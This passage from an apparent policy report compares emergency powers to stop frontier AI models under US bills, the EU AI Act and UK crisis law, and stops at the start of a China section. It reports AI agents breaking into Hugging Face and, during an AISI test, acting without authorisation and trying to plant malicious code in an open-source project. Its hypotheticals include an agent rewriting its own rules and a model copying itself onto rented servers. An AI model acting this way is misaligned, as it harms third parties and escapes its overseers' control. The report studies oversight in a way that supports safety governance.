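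The bill has other gaps in coverage. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that offer those systems to others through a hosted service or something similar. It would not cover smaller companies or those that only publish their models for download. It is unclear whether the Secretary's authority would extend to a model that a large developer uses only internally.

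A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that petitions at the last moment could be offline for a week before it gets a reply. It can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

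A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum daily penalty equals a little over four hours of revenue. The bill also allows the Attorney General to sue, which is the more likely way to enforce an order quickly.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a shutdown lasts until the Secretary or a court ends it. The bill also makes no provision for a Secretary who is ill or cannot be reached. The Homeland Security Act partly fills that gap, since it has a line of succession for vacancies and lets the Secretary delegate functions within the department. The Secretary could authorise CISA's director in advance to sign orders, but the bill does not require this. Without that authorisation, an order could be delayed when the Secretary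 is unavailable.

### Who would hold the power under the other proposals

| Proposal | Who would hold the emergency power | What would justify using it | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | One of four incidents has occurred | House bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | House bill, July 2026; revised version in November |
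| SAFE AI Act | Not named | A "serious and immediate danger" | Outline, 19 November 2026 |
| Senate draft | "The government"; details unsettled | A model judged unsafe for release | No public text by mid-September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | "The state"; no official named | An emergency, not yet defined | Report, 18 November 2026 |

Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. Its emergency section is the most detailed of the five. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk, present or impending, of a single incident that passes the same casualty or damage thresholds as SB 53. The Secretary could therefore act before harm occurs, including against a model that its developer has never released.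 There is no general exclusion for testing.

The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the sponsors say explicitly that the order does not depend on the Under Secretary's "concurrence". The Under Secretary may also be reluctant to object, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. Recommendations could come from outside government as well. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier, and a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), which is a long time for an imminent risk.

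Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this bill requires every order to state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would satisfy the government, information Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and without warning in the most urgent cases. It lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days.

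Under this bill, the company could demand a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without any court considering whether the evidence supported them.

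The section would also be the only route by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems aimed at improvised actions like the June letter. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence users, and a later Secretary could cite it again and argue that the limit does not apply. A court would then have to determine the government's real reason. If Congress passed both House bills as they stand, the Homeland Security Secretary's power would also have to be reconciled with a clause that makes the Commerce Secretary's power exclusive.

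The other federal proposals are less settled. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer promise "targeted emergency authority" in their SAFE AI Act, but they did not say who would hold it in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and were still asking experts for advice on the wording. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the block in federal court. Blocking a release is a different power from stopping a model that thousands of companies already use. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week or so. Four days later there was no public text,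 and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft text, which would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

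California's recommendations also don't specify who would hold the emergency power. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports from developers. That office would be a natural choice. So would the governor, because California's emergency law already gives a governor who proclaims an emergency the state's full police power in the affected area. Nobody has tested whether that power covers an AI model. A proposed ballot initiative, summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, would instead let a state commission issue emergency orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

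Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an anonymous post on a compliance blog, fairly criticizes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" as standards of judgment, because neither proposal says what evidence would meet them. A vaguer standard leaves more to the person who applies it, and these proposals are among those that have yet to name that person.

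### If a governor and Washington disagree

Suppose California passes such a law, and in 2027 Governor Becerra orders a San Francisco developer to take a model offline. The Commerce Secretary wants the model to keep running because banks are using it to repel a cyberattack.

A dispute between California and the federal government would be harder to resolve if the state ordered a model shut down and the federal government wanted it kept running. If the federal government ordered the shutdown and California objected, the model would be shut down, because a governor has no obvious power to make a company defy a federal order.

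Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a Cabinet member's preference does not have the force of law. If federal law only permits the model to run, the developer can comply with both federal law and a state shutdown order by switching it off. But if the President used the Defense Production Act to order the developer to keep supplying the model, the developer could not obey both orders, and the federal one would prevail if it was valid. In practice, the developer might keep the model running only for the customers named in the federal order.

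The developer could also argue that California has no authority to switch off a service in Texas, because the Constitution limits state interference with interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states, so effects in other states alone would not defeat the order. California's case would be weaker against a company with both its offices and its servers outside the state.

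Congress could settle the matter, but the proposals differ. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave room for a state shutdown power. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It doesn't list emergency orders among these areas, and the clause that makes the Commerce Secretary's power exclusive binds only federal officials. California could therefore keep a power to shut models down but lose much of the information it would need to use that power well. Under the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers must now report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is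 an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the law that contains those duties, among the targets of the July text's limits on states. The November revision may have changed this, since Bureau of AI describes it as adding a federal floor for state laws.

Overriding state laws is unpopular with some of both parties' usual allies. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that the June House draft was the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

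Without a federal statute, the developer in San Francisco would probably ask a federal judge for an emergency injunction. The judge, who may never have used the model, would have to decide that weekend whether it stays on.

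## Who decides in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a developer withdraw a dangerous AI model. However, the national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, decide whether Europe faces a political crisis.

### Models and systems have different supervisors

Under *Article 88*, as published by activeMind.legal, the Commission has "exclusive powers" over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and must entrust the work to its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, supervise most AI systems. An AI system is the finished product that people use, such as a bank's chatbot, and the model inside it often comes from another company. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin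 (2026) calls this division a "hybrid enforcement model".

A national authority can demand documents from an AI system's supplier, make the supplier correct the system, or order the system off the national market. It cannot give orders to the developer of the model the system is built on. It can ask the Commission to do so, but the Commission may decline.

An amendment in July moved part of this boundary. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the Commission's powers over models unchanged but gives the AI Office sole charge of many systems whose supplier also made the model, such as ChatGPT, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions, which include systems for critical infrastructure and some that financial institutions provide. The AI Office must notify a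 country's authority before restricting a system it oversees there, but does not need the authority's consent.

The deadlines between the two levels suit ordinary enforcement better than emergencies. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's control breaks the law, the office has up to four months to reply whether it will act. If an authority cannot get information about a model that it needs to investigate a high-risk system, the office has 30 days to supply what is relevant. (High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most strictly, such as software that sorts job applicants.)

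The fastest deadline binds the national authorities, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of a supplier reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk system, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. But the July amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so the seven-day rule probably applies to very little for now. Many governments are also behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

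National regulators can also use other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored access four weeks later. The authority was enforcing privacy law and had no particular expertise in AI safety, but it acted faster than anyone is likely to under the AI Act.

### From an expert alert to a withdrawn model

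The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally warn the AI Office about a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most are academics who serve alongside their jobs. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or when it thinks a model belongs in the Act's top category, models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra safety duties.

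Any member can start drafting an alert, but issuing one takes a simple majority of the whole panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 votes when every seat is filled. The panel's rules have to cover voting by silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects in time, and the panel might reach a majority quickly that way.

Getting evidence is harder. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the panel seek information from a developer only through the AI Office. To make a request, the member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary, disproportionate or a risk to confidentiality. An alert may therefore rest largely on what members know from their own research or the news.

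An alert must include facts, reasons and a contact at the company, but it need not propose a measure, so in this report's terms it is closer to a notification than to a recommendation. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, but has no duty to investigate or to answer by a certain date. A majority of the EU's chosen experts therefore has a weaker claim to a reply than a single national authority with a complaint about a chatbot, which must receive an answer within four months.

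The Commission can also act without any alert, so the panel has no veto. The table shows who controls each step.

| Step | Who may start it | Who may refuse | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Any panel member drafts; a majority issues | The panel, by withholding a majority | None |
| Evaluation of the model | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | AI Office | None |
| Access to the model | Commission | The developer, at the risk of a fine | Set in each decision |
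| Mitigation | Commission, after an evaluation raises serious concern | Commission; the developer, at the risk of a fine | None for the Commission |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | Commission; the developer, at the risk of a fine | None for the Commission |
| Urgent interim measures | Commission, if the developer appears to have broken the Act | Commission | None, and no set expiry |

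Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must evaluate a model before it can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the article does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, which is far more drastic. A court would still expect the Commission to show that a withdrawal was proportionate. Although the article uses the word "request", compliance is mandatory, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

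Under product-safety rules that the Act borrows, developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes such a measure, but the Commission can skip this hearing when the matter is too urgent. Fines take longer because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. A developer that defied a withdrawal order would therefore face no fine for at least three weeks.

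The same regulation, in force since 10 August, contains the EU's nearest equivalent to an emergency shutdown order. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. It can do so on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken the Act.

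One of this power's two weaknesses is that it requires an infringement. A developer could follow every rule and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous. It is also hard to show that a developer has done too little about a risk. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* complained before enforcement began that companies must reduce systemic risks but neither the Act nor its guidance establishes by how much. The ordinary withdrawal power in Article 93 does not require an infringement, so the Commission might prefer to use it and cite urgency to skip the hearing.

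The other weakness is the regulation's legal basis. The Commission wrote it under two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, explicitly grants the power to order them. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only adds a procedure for urgent cases. That reply is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

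It is also unclear who in the Commission would sign the decision. The AI Office does the technical work, but it is a department, and the decision belongs to the 27 politicians who make up the Commission. They can decide together or empower one commissioner to decide. Empowering one in advance would save time in an emergency.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高).

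So far the Commission has mostly asked developers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient.

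On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. That was nearly three months after the Hugging Face attack became public, though members may have discussed the attack privately before then. The panel met again, in person for the first time, on 23 November. No qualified alert, interim measure or forced withdrawal has become public.

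AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the Act is powerful enough because companies face massive fines or even bans. That threat matters to a company that wants European customers, but it is less useful against a model that has not reached the market. Several of the year's worst incidents happened during tests, and withdrawing a model from sale does not stop its developer from running it in-house. The Commission also cannot keep a model available when another government has switched it off, as Europeans found in June.

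### How governments declare a crisis

The Council's main tool is the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). Under a 2018 Council decision, it covers any crisis whose impact or political significance is wide enough to need a response at EU political level. The cause does not matter, so a serious AI incident would fit.

IPCR has three levels. In monitoring mode, officials share the reports they already have. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service write joint analyses for all the governments. Full activation adds crisis meetings, where the country holding the Council's rotating presidency brings together the affected states, EU institutions and outside experts to prepare proposals.

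The presidency decides on full activation, and any member state can ask for it. Full activation is automatic if a state invokes the solidarity clause, a treaty provision for terrorist attacks and disasters. The Commission, the diplomatic service and the Council's secretariat can together start the information-sharing mode, in consultation with the presidency. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of December 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January.

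The presidency has no deadline for activating IPCR, and speed has varied. Croatia's presidency started information-sharing on Covid-19 on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation on 2 March, almost five weeks later. France's presidency fully activated IPCR within three days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. An AI emergency would probably be less obvious at first than an invasion, and so more like Covid-19 in January 2020. Activation brings ministers and ambassadors together and is close to declaring an emergency, but it has no legal consequences and gives nobody the power to stop an AI model.

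The EU's cyber crisis blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025, is a non-binding recommendation on how technical teams, national crisis authorities and politicians should work together. National incident-response teams exchange technical details. Above them, the heads of national cyber crisis agencies coordinate through a network called EU-CyCLONe, which briefs the political level but cannot issue orders. If politicians need to step in, they use the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements.

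EU cybersecurity law defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a single country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. The definition does not require an attacker, so it would cover an AI agent that cripples computer networks by mistake, but it would not cover a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is the least suited to AI incidents. Its drafters had the pandemic's border closures and shortages in mind. When a crisis severely disrupts free movement or essential supply chains, the Commission can propose an emergency mode, but only the Council can activate it, for up to six months at a time. Activation limits the restrictions that governments may impose on each other's goods and workers, and lets the Commission ask companies to provide information or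 prioritize urgent orders. The act could help if an AI failure stopped freight across the continent, but it gives no one the power to switch anything off, and it excludes financial services, including payments.

### A payments failure in three countries

Suppose a Canadian developer runs a powerful model in data centres near Montreal. A Dutch software company has built a fraud-screening agent on the model, and banks in the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia have installed it. One Tuesday in December 2026, the agent starts freezing genuine payments. When staff release them, it rewrites its own rules and freezes them again. By noon, wages are not arriving in the three countries, and nobody knows whether the cause is a criminal, a bad update or the model itself.

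The banks can act first. Each can disconnect the agent and return to its old fraud checks, if those still work, and accept more fraud for a few days. Banks must tell their financial supervisors within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. Gomez and colleagues list disruption in two or more member states among the thresholds for a major incident. If a bank hesitates, its supervisor can press it to disconnect the agent. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Supervisors can protect the banks they oversee, but cannot tell the Canadian developer what to do.

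The national AI authorities have less to contribute. They supervise the agent because the Dutch company built it on another company's model. They could investigate, but they would have few rules to enforce, because the Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring but exempts software that detects financial fraud. If the Canadian developer had sold the agent to the banks itself, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model.

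In this case, the AI Office supervises only the model. The Act applies to the developer wherever it is based, because it covers any provider that places its model on the EU market, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The Dutch company can complain to the Commission that the developer broke its obligations, using the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The developer may not have to report anything yet, because the Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and frozen wages can usually still be paid on Wednesday.

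At two o'clock an AI Office official reaches the developer's safety team. If the developer agrees to suspend the Dutch company's account, the agent stops without an order. If it refuses, the Commission can order the model off the EU market, but that would cut off hospitals and factories in 24 countries where payments still work. A narrower restriction would be better, but the Commission would still need enough evidence that the model was at fault. Most of that evidence is in the banks' logs. The banks' financial supervisors can demand the logs, but the AI Office has no quick way to obtain them.

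Meanwhile, a member of the scientific panel in Lisbon drafts a qualified alert and seeks 30 more votes. The national cyber agencies are already talking through EU-CyCLONe, because an incident affecting three countries counts as large-scale. They can compare traces of an intrusion and advise the banks. Portugal asks the Irish presidency to activate IPCR, and Ireland can agree that evening without hearing from the panel or the AI Office. The internal market emergency mode does not help because the problem is in payments.

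No rule links the expert panel's alert to the political decision to activate IPCR. Under Article 90, the panel sends its alert to the AI Office, and the Commission must inform the AI Board before using its powers to assess the alert. The board's members come from national governments, but most are officials who deal with AI regulation, and they have no duty to warn the presidency or EU-CyCLONe. Activating IPCR does not oblige the Commission to examine the model or consult the panel.

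In practice, Commission officials would probably pass the alert to the presidency and EU-CyCLONe, since the Commission receives the alert, joins EU-CyCLONe's work in a large-scale incident and helps write the IPCR analyses. But that depends on the right officials talking to each other on a busy day. The EU could require the AI Office to forward every qualified alert to the presidency and EU-CyCLONe within an hour or two, with confidential details removed. Otherwise, the ambassadors could hold their first crisis meeting on Tuesday night without knowing that the panel had sent an alert that afternoon.

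## Who decides in the United Kingdom?

British ministers decide whether an AI incident is an emergency, but the government has not said publicly which of them would lead the response. AISI can advise them but cannot issue orders, and no British law gives a minister a specific power to stop an AI model. The strongest general power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws quickly and seek Parliament's approval afterwards.

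### How the government runs a crisis

The UK government's crisis manual, the *Amber Book*, leaves most emergencies to the police, councils, hospitals and other local bodies. A lead department takes over when they need national help. If the problem exceeds that department's powers or its effects spread across sectors, ministers deal with it in COBR. The manual also lists "a rare and/or unique event" among the signs that COBR is needed, so a serious AI incident might qualify before anyone has measured the damage.

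Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office can conclude that a meeting is needed. The Cabinet Office then advises the Prime Minister's office on whether to call one. Officials normally meet first to work out what ministers need to decide. The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state usually chairs the ministers' meeting.

COBR has no fixed membership. The chair decides who attends, so AISI's experts would need an invitation. The government's chief scientific adviser usually attends when ministers need scientific advice, and the Cabinet Office can ask for SAGE, the emergency scientific advisory group, to meet.

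Decisions that ministers agree in COBR bind the whole government, but COBR has no legal power over anyone else. To get a model taken offline, a minister or regulator needs a statute that allows them to order it, or someone has to persuade the company.

Under the manual, a senior official called the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner advises the lead minister and makes sure that decisions are made in time. If it isn't clear who that official is, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, does the job until appointing somebody else.

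### No published lead for AI

The UK government's list of lead departments, last updated in August 2023, covers 46 types of emergency, and AI is not one of them. The list leaves out a few risks on national security grounds, so a secret entry for AI may exist, but a hospital manager trying to work out whom to call would not be able to see it.

The published entries mostly assign a lead department according to what has failed, regardless of the cause. The Treasury leads when financial services fail, and the health department leads when hospitals in England do. The runaway hospital agent described earlier also stopped card payments at two banks, so the incident would have two lead departments. If it spread to a hospital in Glasgow, the Scottish Government would be a third leader. Britain has had trouble with shared responsibility before, notably when the bank Northern Rock failed in 2007.

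Ministers have not filled the gap when asked. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of the country's main risks, would include loss of control. In a February parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a long-term challenge. Another question was about how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control. In the government's answer of 5 March, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026) described AISI's research and a £27 million research fund but did not name a lead department or a plan.

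Both ministers spoke before July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* reassigned AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms to the culture department. The 2023 list still names DSIT as responsible for telecoms failures.

The Cabinet Office is now the obvious lead for an AI emergency. It has the AI experts and policy staff, it runs COBR, and it already leads when no other department is the clear choice. A warning from AISI would not have to leave the department. But the Cabinet Office does not regulate banks, hospitals or power companies, so it would still need the departments that do.

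The government appears to know its plans are incomplete. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle.

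### Making emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act allows ministers to make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws, when three conditions hold:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, because existing law might be too slow or too weak;
- the need for them is urgent.

The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Within those limits, they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. For instance, they could require a data centre to shut down particular servers or every hospital to disconnect a piece of software. They cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

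Normally the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. A senior minister can make them alone if arranging the Order would cause "serious delay", which the Act defines as a delay that might itself cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or limit it. Whoever makes the regulations must state at the start what the emergency is and that the Act's conditions are met, so Britain needs no separate declaration of emergency.

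"Senior minister" here means only the Prime Minister, secretaries of state and the commissioners of the Treasury. Narayan, now the AI minister, attends Cabinet but is only a minister of state, so he could not sign. Louise Haigh, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, probably could, but only because she is also First Secretary of State, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). A successor without that second title might need a colleague to sign.

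Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them, and Parliament can also amend or cancel them. If Parliament is due to be away for more than five days, it must return within five days. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. These limits are much tighter than those in the American Kill Switch bill, which sets no expiry date.

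The procedure is less well suited to software. According to the UK government's appendices to the *Amber Book*, the lead department drafts the regulations, so a dispute about who leads could delay the text as well as the meeting. The Act also requires an emergency coordinator for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and for each English region where the regulations apply. A nationwide order to disconnect an AI agent would therefore need about a dozen coordinators, an arrangement better suited to a flood. Officials also have little practice with these powers. Ministers did not use them even for Covid-19, when Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act.

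### Would loss of control count?

Under the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Threats to human welfare include deaths, damage to property, and disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money. The hospital agent incident would meet two of these criteria by half past ten on Saturday night.

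A model that had copied itself onto rented servers in Slough and then done nothing else would be a harder case. Ministers could not rely on the security ground, because a runaway model is neither war nor terrorism. They would have to show that it threatened serious damage to human welfare. The threat alone would count as an emergency, but they would need a credible account of what the model might do next. AISI's advice would matter most here, because a court could later examine whether the minister had good grounds for acting.

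The location of the servers is a bigger obstacle for ministers than the definition of an emergency. Most frontier models run abroad, where British emergency regulations have no force. Ministers could make British networks and customers stop using an American model, but they would need the developer or the US government to stop the model itself.

Ministers would also have to consider existing powers first, because they can lawfully make emergency regulations only if other laws might not work in time.

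| Law | Who could act | What it might achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003 | A secretary of state, through the regulator Ofcom | Suspend or restrict a telecoms network or service to protect public safety or national security | Reaches the network that carries the model, along with its other traffic |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | A secretary of state | Make telecoms companies stop using a named supplier's products | National security only, and telecoms companies only |
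| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Sector regulators | Make hospitals, utilities and other essential services fix security failings | Meant for routine enforcement |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A secretary of state | Give national security directions to regulated companies, including large data centres | Still a bill in October 2026 |

The bill would help most. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, but that status does not let a minister switch one off. In October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening the bill and related rules to protect essential services from loss of control over AI. The government also wants to work out how companies should report near misses. It has not committed to any particular wording.

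For now, as in the European payments case, the hospital agent's users and developer could stop it fastest, and they would not need an order to do so. Emergency regulations would be useful if one of them refused, or if thousands of organisations had to act at once.

### Expert advice without the power to give orders

AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Developers have agreed to let it test their models, sometimes with safety filters switched off so that it can see what the models can do. AISI cannot demand access, block a release or order a shutdown. Narayan told Parliament in December that its role is to "build an evidence base" so that the government understands the risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

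Some MPs doubt that voluntary arrangements are enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in September what incident reporting the government requires and whether companies' voluntary commitments are still enough. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

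Narayan said in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but ministers have not announced a bill that would let anyone shut down a model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to cover.

AISI's influence has nevertheless grown. On 29 November its directors warned the Prime Minister in writing that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He then set out four principles, including that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong and that developers must report incidents rapidly (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI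 debate with Andy Burnham*). The Straits Times reports that he wants a deal among the G20 countries in 2027 (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

AISI can evidently get the Prime Minister's attention within a day. But the letter was a general warning, written without time pressure. In an emergency, AISI's staff would have to reach somebody at night and recommend a particular measure based on incomplete evidence.

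### When AISI's own test went wrong

In late July 2026 AISI itself caused an incident when AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

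AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the behaviour to between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, through general monitoring rather than anything set up to watch the test. The staff running the test began checking within minutes. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who were affected. It went public on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Parliament, which does not normally sit in August, received a written statement on 7 September (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Anthropic left the episode out of its September review of similar incidents and promised a separate assessment,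 which it published in October. AISI published a further analysis the same month.

AISI's public summary does not mention when it told ministers, or whether it told the COBR Unit or the NCSC. AISI may have told them all within the hour. But the discovery came at an awkward time, six days after the government announced that it would abolish AISI's parent department. Two weeks after that announcement, the government had still not said what ministers' portfolios would be, and MPs could not tell where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

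AISI handled the incident well by the standards of 2026. It found the problem within about three days, whereas Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. AISI also admitted mistakes, including being too slow to reconsider giving such capable models open internet access. But AISI had run the test itself, and it also judged how serious the incident was, investigated it and wrote the public account. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but in August the two were still discussing what the review would cover.

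This would matter far more in an emergency. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to hospital software. Ministers would have asked AISI how bad the damage was, and AISI's staff would have been assessing the results of their own test. They would also have had fewer tools, because AISI had cut off internal access to its most capable models as a precaution. Even honest people in that position can underestimate a problem or wait for one more check before calling a minister.

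AISI's move to the Cabinet Office makes this conflict of interest harder to manage. Under the *Amber Book*, if a department's regulatory duties prevent it from leading a response properly, the Cabinet Office looks for a more suitable one. This works when the Cabinet Office is neutral, but after another incident at AISI, it would be advising the Prime Minister on whether to convene COBR over a failure in its own department.

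One inexpensive safeguard would be to require AISI to report any serious incident of its own to the NCSC and the Cabinet Office at the same time. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and has its own experts in computer intrusions. It would still need AISI to explain what the model had done, but it could alert the Prime Minister's office without waiting for AISI or the Cabinet Office to agree that the incident was serious.

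## How do central and local authorities share the decision in China?

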